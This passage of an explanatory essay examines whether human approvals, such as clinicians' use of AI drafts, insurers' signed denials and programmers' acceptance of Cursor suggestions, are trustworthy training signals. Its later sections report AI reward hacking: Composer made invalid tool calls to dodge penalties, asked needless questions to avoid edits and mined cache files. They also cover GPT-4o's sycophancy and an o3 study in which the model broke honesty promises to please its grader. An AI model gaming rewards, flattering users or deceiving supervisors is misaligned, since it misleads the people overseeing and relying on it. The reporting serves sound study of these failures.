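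A draft can go unused for reasons unrelated to its quality, so the other four fifths were not necessarily rejections. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that never received a reply. Some clinicians may have used their usual reply button out of habit, or decided that reading the draft would take longer than writing two sentences. Starting from a draft also saved little time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without.

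Draft quality had some effect on use. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent as the health system improved its instructions to the model, and staff were more likely to use shorter, more informative drafts. But physicians tended to prefer concise, neutral text, while support staff were more receptive to warmth, so one group might use a draft that the other would reject. A used draft is also ambiguous evidence of quality, because "Start with Draft" records only the first click, and the clinician may have replaced every sentence afterwards.

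A study at Dartmouth suggests caution about treating an ignored AI draft and the clinician's own reply as a preference pair. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) collected 146,000 patient messages with the replies that clinicians had sent between 2020 and 2024. The clinicians had written these replies themselves, and the researchers estimated how much editing a model's draft would have needed by comparing it with a clinician's reply. The university's article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the mistaken impression that doctors were editing live AI drafts.

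The researchers also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and tested how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another. A colleague's reply would have reduced editing by only 24 percent, compared with 25 to 26 percent for drafts from the best models. These figures probably understate how useful the drafts would be, because a clinician who started from a colleague's reply would keep sentences they wouldn't have written themselves, as translators do. Even so, a model's draft can differ from what the clinician sent about as much as a competent colleague's reply would. If a developer marks every unused draft as worse than the reply that was sent, much of what the model learns will be individual taste.

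Some of the differences matter. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI replied that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Across the paper's test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, compared with 2 percent for untrained models. Fine-tuning on 144,000 real exchanges left the models' figure at 2 percent, possibly because clinicians wrote two of the three test sets for the study, with guidance on what a good reply should contain, while the training replies came from ordinary working days. Training on preference pairs that the researchers built to teach the missing elements raised the figure to 29 percent.

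## Insurance denials signed in seconds

Unlike editing a message, reviewing an insurance denial may leave no record of the doctor's work except a signature. The best-known case suggests that a signature can be very weak evidence that the doctor considered the claim.

In March 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". PxDx uses a list of tests and treatments, each with the conditions for which Cigna accepts it. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, then signs the denial. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and the signature is supposed to meet that requirement.

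PxDx is software that proposes an output a person has to approve, even though it isn't a language model and Cigna says it isn't AI at all. The output is a denial, so a reviewer who approves it turns down the patient's claim.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches and never opened the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, estimating that 50 denials took ten seconds.

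That estimate works out to 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the documented average, so the exact time is uncertain. The number of denials is stronger evidence. One medical director signed 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each and about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, at two minutes each. Whatever the true average was, the director can't have read all those files. The counts come from a company spreadsheet, and Cigna didn't respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

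The system made it worthwhile to deny cheap claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had often been cheaper for Cigna to pay small bills without checking them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It added the test after officials estimated that Cigna would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million in medical costs.

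### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) also quotes Cigna as saying that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna added that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna denies a claim.

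Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory". It also quoted the article's report that Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, had said the system let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegations in the paragraph containing the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds, without giving other figures there. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

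The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't settle whether the 1.2-second figure is right. The judge dismissed all claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs' denials hadn't gone through PxDx.

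However, the judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to members. The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they used the system. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

The case is still some way from trial. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and allowing arguments on that request to continue until March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

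The 2025 order includes a Cigna medical officer's statement that every PxDx denial produces a letter listing the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy applied. Someone could use those letters to run a corrected list on the old claims. But the letters record the software's basis for the denial, and a developer could not learn from the signature what the doctor thought.

### Why some approvals carry no information

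Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. An attentive reviewer rejects 60 percent of the wrong outputs and, by mistake or out of preference, 5 percent of the right ones. A rubber-stamp reviewer rejects 2 percent of all outputs, right or wrong.

| | Attentive reviewer | Rubber-stamp reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 100 | 60 | 2 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 900 | 45 | 18 |
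| Share wrong among rejections | 57% | 10% |
| Share wrong among approvals | 4.5% | 10% |

The attentive reviewer sorts the outputs into a group with few errors and a group that is mostly faulty. The rubber-stamp reviewer's two groups differ in size but have the same error rate, so knowing an output's group doesn't help predict whether it is wrong.

More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, r the catch rate and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

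share wrong among approvals = e(1 − r) / [ e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − s) ]

When r equals s, the reviewer's behaviour cancels out and the result is e. The same thing happens in reinforcement learning if an approval gives a reward of 1 and a rejection gives 0. Right outputs then receive 1 − s on average and wrong ones receive 1 − r, so the average advantage of being right is r − s. This advantage is 0.55 with the attentive reviewer, but zero with the rubber-stamp reviewer no matter how many approvals are collected.

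Real records come from a mixture of reviewers. If each of these two reviewers handled 1,000 outputs and the developer pooled the results, 7.4 percent of the approvals would be wrong, not much better than the original 10 percent. About half of the 125 rejections would be wrong outputs, because 105 of the rejections would come from the attentive reviewer. Pooling therefore reduces the usefulness of rejections less than that of approvals. A code for each reviewer would let the developer separate the two sets of records, but the developer would need other evidence to tell which reviewer was the attentive one.

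For doctors who sign every denial, r and s are both zero, so the error rate among signed denials equals the software's error rate. Muney may be right that Cigna was entitled to deny nearly all of these claims, but the signatures would look the same if half of the denials had been wrong.

A second review doesn't help if the second reviewer applies the same rule. Cigna denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a physician it covered, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. A developer who saw only the first two decisions would have recorded the wrong answer as one that two doctors agreed on.

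### What appeals show about UnitedHealth's denials

Van Terheyden's denial was wrong, but the error came to light only because he kept appealing. Cigna estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who wasn't involved in developing PxDx, said he could see why an insurer might deny everything and "see which ones come back on appeal". Using appeals to measure errors creates a selective labels problem, because nobody checks the denials that patients accept.

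A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, shows how badly that can mislead. It concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023). The plaintiffs are members, or represent deceased members, of Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to the government's traditional Medicare insurance. They allege that UnitedHealth uses the predictions to cut off payment even when a patient's doctors recommend more care.

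The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but neither figure is a measurement of nH Predict's denials. The 90 percent is the share of denials that the plaintiffs allege are reversed on appeal. They assert it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't know it first-hand. The 0.2 percent comes from a study by KFF, a health policy organization, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, a different kind of insurance.

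The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both figures and adds that appeals reverse over 80 percent of denied requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment). UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and says the 90 percent figure appears to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market, including other companies' plans.

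Even if both figures were right, they wouldn't imply a 90 percent error rate. For every 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. If every appeal reached the correct result, 18 denials would be wrong and two right, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98 percent, if all of them were wrong.

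Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. If wrongly denied patients are k times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones, the share of all denials that are wrong is 9/(9 + k).

| How likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal, compared with the others | Share of all denials that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 95% |
| Equally likely | 90% |
| 10 times as likely | 47% |
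| 100 times as likely | 8% |

The "90% error rate" is therefore correct only if being wrongly denied has no effect on whether a patient appeals. That seems unlikely, since people with a strong case and a supportive doctor have more reason to appeal. But the complaint alleges that illness and lack of money stop patients from appealing, and those who most need care may be the least able to do so. The appeals data can't show which effect is larger.

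Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers made the same leap after the Cigna story. ProPublica reported that she cited an overturn rate of about 80 percent for certain prior-authorization denials. She wrote to Cigna that if the figure was at all representative, PxDx was leaving policyholders to pay for care that their insurance should cover. To be representative, the figure would have to hold despite differences in the type of denial and in who chose to appeal.

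An appeal can also end in the wrong decision. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the UnitedHealth case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home while he was still relearning to balance, and rejected his appeal. Medicare's appeals process has five stages, and most people won't complete them all. If a patient gives up after losing the first appeal, the record shows only that the denial was upheld, as it would have for van Terheyden if he had stopped there.

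The plaintiffs also allege, and UnitedHealth denies, that managers set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1 percent of the number of days nH Predict predicted, and disciplined staff who departed from the predictions. If so, staff agreed with the model because they had to, and some patients would have gone home on the predicted day because the payments stopped. Even the medical outcomes would then be unreliable as training data, because the recorded lengths of stay would make the predictions look accurate. Retraining nH Predict on those stays would teach it to repeat its own predictions.

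The case may produce better evidence. A judge allowed claims for breach of contract to continue (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). In March 2026, the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgment (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The order depended on plan materials stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). As in the Cigna case, the lawsuit continues because the insurer promised human review. The court has dismissed most of the other claims, and as of September 2026 it hadn't allowed the plaintiffs to represent a wider class.

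### What a random re-review would add

An insurer could estimate how many of its denials are wrong by choosing some at random and having independent doctors decide them again from the full file. Suppose the doctors re-examined 20 randomly chosen denials and found 18 wrong, the same numbers as in the appeals example. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all denials that are wrong would run from about 70 to 97 percent, compared with the range of 0.18 to 99.98 percent in the appeals example.

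If reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen denials and found 40 wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall error rate would be about 7 to 13 percent. Appeals can't give a range that narrow unless patients appeal nearly every denial, because the denials they don't appeal could all be right or all be wrong. If patients appealed half of all denials, the range of possible error rates would still be 50 percentage points wide.

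The cost also looks manageable. If each full review cost $300, in line with the "few hundred dollars" that former executives gave for an ordinary denial, reviewing 400 denials would cost $120,000, and reviewing all 300,000 PxDx denials would cost $90 million. A company could therefore afford to estimate its error rate even if it couldn't afford to fully review every denial.

The doctors who re-review the claims shouldn't see the original decision, because it may anchor their judgment, and they need more information than the software had. Former Cigna doctors complained that claims routed for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. A wrong rule in a list like PxDx's also produces the same error every time it applies, so the insurer should sample each common procedure separately. Otherwise the wrong denials from a bad rule for vitamin D tests could go unnoticed among thousands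 of correct denials for other procedures.

The sample should also include claims that the software approved. Patients don't appeal when an insurer pays a bill it could have refused, so there is almost no evidence of those errors in appeals. A developer who learned only from successful appeals would see only wrongful denials and would train the model to approve more claims, even if it already approved too many.

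### Signs of rubber-stamp review

A developer who receives records from a deployer usually won't also get a second review of a random sample. The developer may still be able to tell from the records whether the reviewers were paying attention, though none of the usual signs is reliable alone.

The time spent on an approval is the most obvious evidence of whether the reviewer read the output. People read roughly four words a second, so 1.2 seconds is enough for about five words. If an approval took less time than anyone would need to read the output, that is good evidence that nobody read it at that point. A longer time doesn't show that someone did, because a reviewer may open a document and leave the desk. Software that logs time by batch can also mislead. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on one difficult claim and none on the other 49, the average is 12 seconds each, which understates the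 time spent on the first claim and overstates the time spent on the rest.

Fast approval can also be right. Two seconds may be plenty to check a single date when the source is next to it on the screen. The reviewer may have read the output earlier in another program, or may simply be quick, like some of the translators. How long a review should take depends on what the reviewer is supposed to add. If the only question were whether a diagnosis code appears on a list, a doctor who spent five minutes on it would add nothing to the software's check. The 1.2 seconds looks bad because judging medical necessity is supposed to involve the patient's records.

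Managers can also distort the measure. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, which gave them little incentive to open a file. If a deployer set a minimum time instead, reviewers would probably wait before clicking.

A rejection rate that never changes is another warning sign. In the example above, the attentive reviewer rejects 10.5 percent of outputs. That figure would rise to 16 percent if a worse version of the model doubled the error rate from 10 to 20 percent, and fall to 7.75 percent if a better version halved the error rate to 5 percent. The rubber-stamp reviewer would reject 2 percent in all three cases.

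But the rejection rate also stays steady when the model and its work don't change, so the comparison is most useful when the developer knows that quality has changed. It needs a fair amount of data, since the rate for a reviewer who handles 50 outputs a month will swing by several percentage points by chance. A deadline or a new employee can also change the rate. And if a manager expects everyone to reject about 5 percent, a reviewer can meet the target by rejecting outputs at random.

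Seeded errors are the best test because they measure the catch rate directly. When the difference is this large, only a few are needed. With ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches 60 percent will almost always find at least two, while one who rejects 2 percent of everything will find that many less than 2 percent of the time. In an insurance queue, a suitable seed would be a proposed denial that looks fine from the codes but is clearly wrong once the doctor opens the file.

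Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A high score can also mislead if the test contains only errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get full marks. The test needs known correct outputs as well, to estimate s, because the difference between r and s is what matters for training. If the model is very good, a reviewer who does well on the seeds should still approve nearly everything else. When a model makes one error in a thousand outputs, careful and careless reviewers have nearly the same approval rates, and both may be fast. Seeding can still distinguish them, which is its main advantage over the other two signs.

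### Permission requests from AI agents

A new kind of rapid approval occurs with AI coding agents, which may ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how many users had stopped paying attention. Suppose that 1 percent of requests are harmful. Users who refuse 7 percent of requests at random would have a 93 percent approval rate. So would users who refuse 60 percent of the harmful requests, and also refuse 6.5 percent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they had changed their minds about the task. The second group's attention would reduce the harmful share of approved requests from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

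Even the careful users' refusals would be poor training data for recognizing danger, because more than nine in ten would be of harmless requests. A developer would learn more from what the user did next, such as asking for a different command or undoing a change they had approved a minute earlier.

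## Cursor's coding models, trained on what programmers accept

Cursor makes an AI code editor, records what programmers do with the code its models write, and turns those records into a reward for training the models. It is probably the clearest public example of a developer training on what users accept in routine use. Programmers accept a suggestion if they want the code. They aren't required to review it at that point, and any formal code review comes later.

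Programmers don't have to review Cursor's suggestions, which probably makes an acceptance more informative than a doctor's signature on an insurance denial. A programmer who doesn't want a suggestion can just keep typing, whereas Cigna's doctors had to sign to clear their queue, so approving was the quickest way to finish.

Cursor both runs the editor and trains the models, so it gets the log without anyone having to send it, though customers may not have agreed to this. Cursor (2026) announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had bought the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the start of December.

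### The reward for an accepted suggestion

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. When Cursor described the training in September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

Many of these requests have no good answer, because the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next. A wrong guess distracts the programmer, so the system needs a way to decide when to show nothing. One option is a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot skipped the suggestion.

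Cursor built the decision into the model instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model suggests nothing

If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

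This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes the reward will show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above that level. The developer can set any threshold t by giving 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection, which makes the average reward p − t. Giving 1 for an acceptance and 0 for everything else would set the threshold at zero, and the model would increase its average reward by showing even suggestions that almost everyone rejects.

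The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

The simple formula doesn't account for whether the code is correct. A faulty suggestion that 90 percent of programmers would accept gets an average reward of 0.65. A correct but unfamiliar suggestion that only 20 percent would accept gets an average of -0.05, so the model learns to withhold it.

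### Fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate

Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and that programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely moved:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Suppose programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new model would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would still accept about 30 of them. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

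Showing fewer suggestions could by itself account for most of this gain. If the old model had withheld 21 of every 100 suggestions, all of them ones that programmers were going to reject, its acceptance rate would have risen from 30 to 38 percent, a 27 percent increase, without any improvement in its code. No model can predict rejections that accurately, and the old model would also have withheld some suggestions that programmers would have accepted, so some of the new model's suggestions were probably better too. The two published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the gain came from withholding suggestions and how much came from better ones.

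Programmers may be happy with fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate leaves out requests for which the model suggested nothing, and those are likely to include the hard ones. Someone working on an unusual algorithm might get no help while the rate goes up. The AI developer also learns little from these requests, because programmers can't accept or reject a suggestion they never saw. This is a selective labels problem caused by the model's own behaviour. Some randomness in that behaviour limits the damage, since the model will occasionally suggest something where it would usually suggest nothing.

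GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes another weakness of acceptance rates. The company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, but later realized that this could favor a large number of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep, because they sometimes accept code and delete it soon afterwards.

### A new version of Composer every five hours

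Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but a simulated computer is much easier to build than a simulated programmer. The experiments on simulated editors described earlier had the same difficulty. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor adds training on real users:

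1. Cursor releases a version of the model and collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's work with it.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
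5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The speed matters because of how this kind of training works. With x for the state of the code, y for what the model does and R for the reward, the method (called policy gradient) moves the model's parameters in the direction of

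the average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction that makes y more probable. A positive reward makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The average has to be taken over the current model's behavior, but after an update the old records come from the previous version of the model.

For example, suppose yesterday's model made its suggestions too long, so programmers accepted the shorter ones more often. The first update on those records helps by shortening the suggestions. Ten more updates on the same records would keep shortening them, even though no programmer has responded to suggestions that short. Amazon's translation researchers had the same problem with corrections of an older system's drafts, but Cursor can release the new model and collect fresh responses by the evening.

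Few deployers could copy this. Tab receives 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large batches to make progress because even fresh data is so noisy. A hospital with a few hundred doctors editing notes would need far longer to collect a batch, and might not want its AI scribe to change several times a day.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. These are the company's own results:

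| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the starting rates or a margin of error, and they don't define how long an edit has to stay. The improvements are small but could be worth having if they accumulate over many cycles.

Whether an edit stays is in one way a better measure than whether the programmer pressed a key, because the programmer has had time to run the code. But a programmer who never looks at Composer's edit leaves it in place and so counts as satisfied, whereas ignoring a Tab suggestion doesn't count as accepting it. The share of edits that stay could also rise because the model attempts fewer difficult ones.

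Cursor has since used its records for a more general model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company and SpaceXAI trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. The training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the company's private test. Cursor said it had removed the copy from the training data for future models.

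### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Cursor's account is unusually useful because it describes two cases of reward hacking in a product that people were using.

The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so a task with an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

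Training can encourage broken calls without ever rewarding them. If a proper attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in ten, and success scores 1 and failure −1, proper attempts average −0.8, so training makes them less probable. Because the probabilities of all the model's possible outputs must add up to one, making valid calls less probable makes broken ones more probable, even though the broken calls are left out of training. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in training as negative examples.

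The same gap can appear in workplace records. One of the Irvine studies left out the empty sections of clinical notes. A developer who trained an AI scribe on notes filtered this way would never penalize it for a draft so bad that the doctor deleted it.

The other hack was harder to recognize. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. So it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions.

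Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalize questions. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer could always do better by asking more and editing less, however rarely it already edited. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and adjusted the reward until the share stabilized.

Cursor intended Tab to get a reward of 0 when it made no suggestion, because the programmer can just carry on. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets a question back has to answer it, and still has the bug. The developer therefore has to decide, for each kind of job, how much to penalize a model for not acting. An AI clinical scribe rewarded for needing few corrections could similarly learn to leave out anything the doctor might change.

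### Do users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working software and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Neither of Cursor's examples shows users exposing the problem. The company caught the excess questions by monitoring, and it doesn't say how it found the broken calls. Users could still expose such problems, since a programmer who gets a fourth question instead of an edit will be annoyed, and some will say so.

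Developers can also catch models cheating in simulations. In one kind of training task for Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and had the model reimplement it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools rather than through users.

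The larger problem is errors that users don't notice. Jackson and colleagues are right that raising the reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want, but a reward made from users' reactions can capture only what they react to. Suppose a programmer asks for code that loads customer records, and the model can write three versions. The acceptance rates below are invented, and the rewards come from the simple Tab example.

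| Version of the code | Programmers who accept it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes when a record is damaged | 10% | −0.15 |
| Silently skips damaged records | 90% | 0.65 |
| Reports damaged records and loads the rest | 95% | 0.70 |

Moving from the crash to the silent fault gains 0.80, and moving from there to the correct version gains only another 0.05. Training would quickly remove the visible failure, but the reward for removing the hidden one would be very small. If the correct version were longer and programmers accepted it slightly less often, training would favor the silent fault. Users wouldn't report the fault, at least until someone looked for a missing customer.

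This assumption is plausible, given how often people missed a coding agent's silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw can go unnoticed in the code for months.

Cursor expects agents to work for hours between responses from the user. It thinks the feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a complete result. But the user will also have much more code to check, which could instead make the feedback less clear.

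Longer tasks also make a rejection harder to learn from. A task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the final reward is weak evidence of which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that corrects individual steps. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those changed probabilities without the hint. Cursor constructs these hints itself, but a reviewer's written reason could perhaps serve as one. The reason would then be much more valuable as training data than the approval.

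### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Giving users' approval too much influence had already caused problems at OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

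OpenAI trains on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but called this an early assessment. Because OpenAI made several changes together, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

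The tests before release matter more to Cursor's argument. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive signals, and later called that the wrong decision.

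So the users' reactions in the trial didn't expose the fault. Wider use exposed it within about two days, as OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback from a much larger group. That partly supports Cursor. But flattery is fairly easy to recognize once people compare conversations, whereas other users can't help spot a hidden bug in one company's code.

The practical lesson also applies to workplace approvals, although programmers can run the code they review, while ChatGPT's users were rating answers, often on personal matters. A developer who adds workplace approvals to a model's training should keep a separate reward that those approvals don't influence, such as a check of random outputs by independent experts, and should be slow to overrule the experts when the approvals disagree.

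### Models that side with their grader

Rewarding approval may also change how a model behaves in situations that training didn't cover. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models come to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training.

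This is difficult to test because a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to do what its developer intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The researchers therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task but OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For a second copy, they reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor to be honest.

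Højmark and colleagues applied this to two saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from earlier and later in a training run that had no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

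Training that directly rewarded cheating had a stronger effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results don't show that Composer or any other model trained on acceptances behaves this way. The o3 versions were never released, and their grader was a program. That grader was also separate from the user, so it could reward something the user didn't want. When a programmer's acceptance is the reward, the user is in effect the grader, and pleasing the grader will usually mean being useful.

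The two differ when programmers accept code they wouldn't want if they understood it, such as the code that silently skips damaged records. A model that had learned to aim at acceptance would write more of that code for people it predicted wouldn't check. Cursor could test for this by adapting the same method. It could train one copy of Composer on documents describing programmers who test every edit and another on documents describing programmers who rarely look, then count the hidden defects in each copy's code.

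## Software maintainers deciding whether to merge AI-written code

When a programmer accepts a suggestion in an editor like Cursor, only that programmer's copy of the code changes. Many software teams require code review, in which another person must approve a change before it enters the shared code. This requirement is much older than language models. On GitHub, the contributor opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line. A maintainer (someone responsible for the project) may comment or ask for revisions, then merges the change into the shared code or closes the request.

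GitHub keeps the proposed code, revisions, comments and the decision on whether to merge it, and anyone can read these records for public projects. An AI developer could evaluate a model by using these decisions to estimate how much of its code an experienced maintainer would accept.

### METR's experiment

AI developers usually grade coding models with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes tests the model can't see. In March 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported how maintainers judged such solutions.

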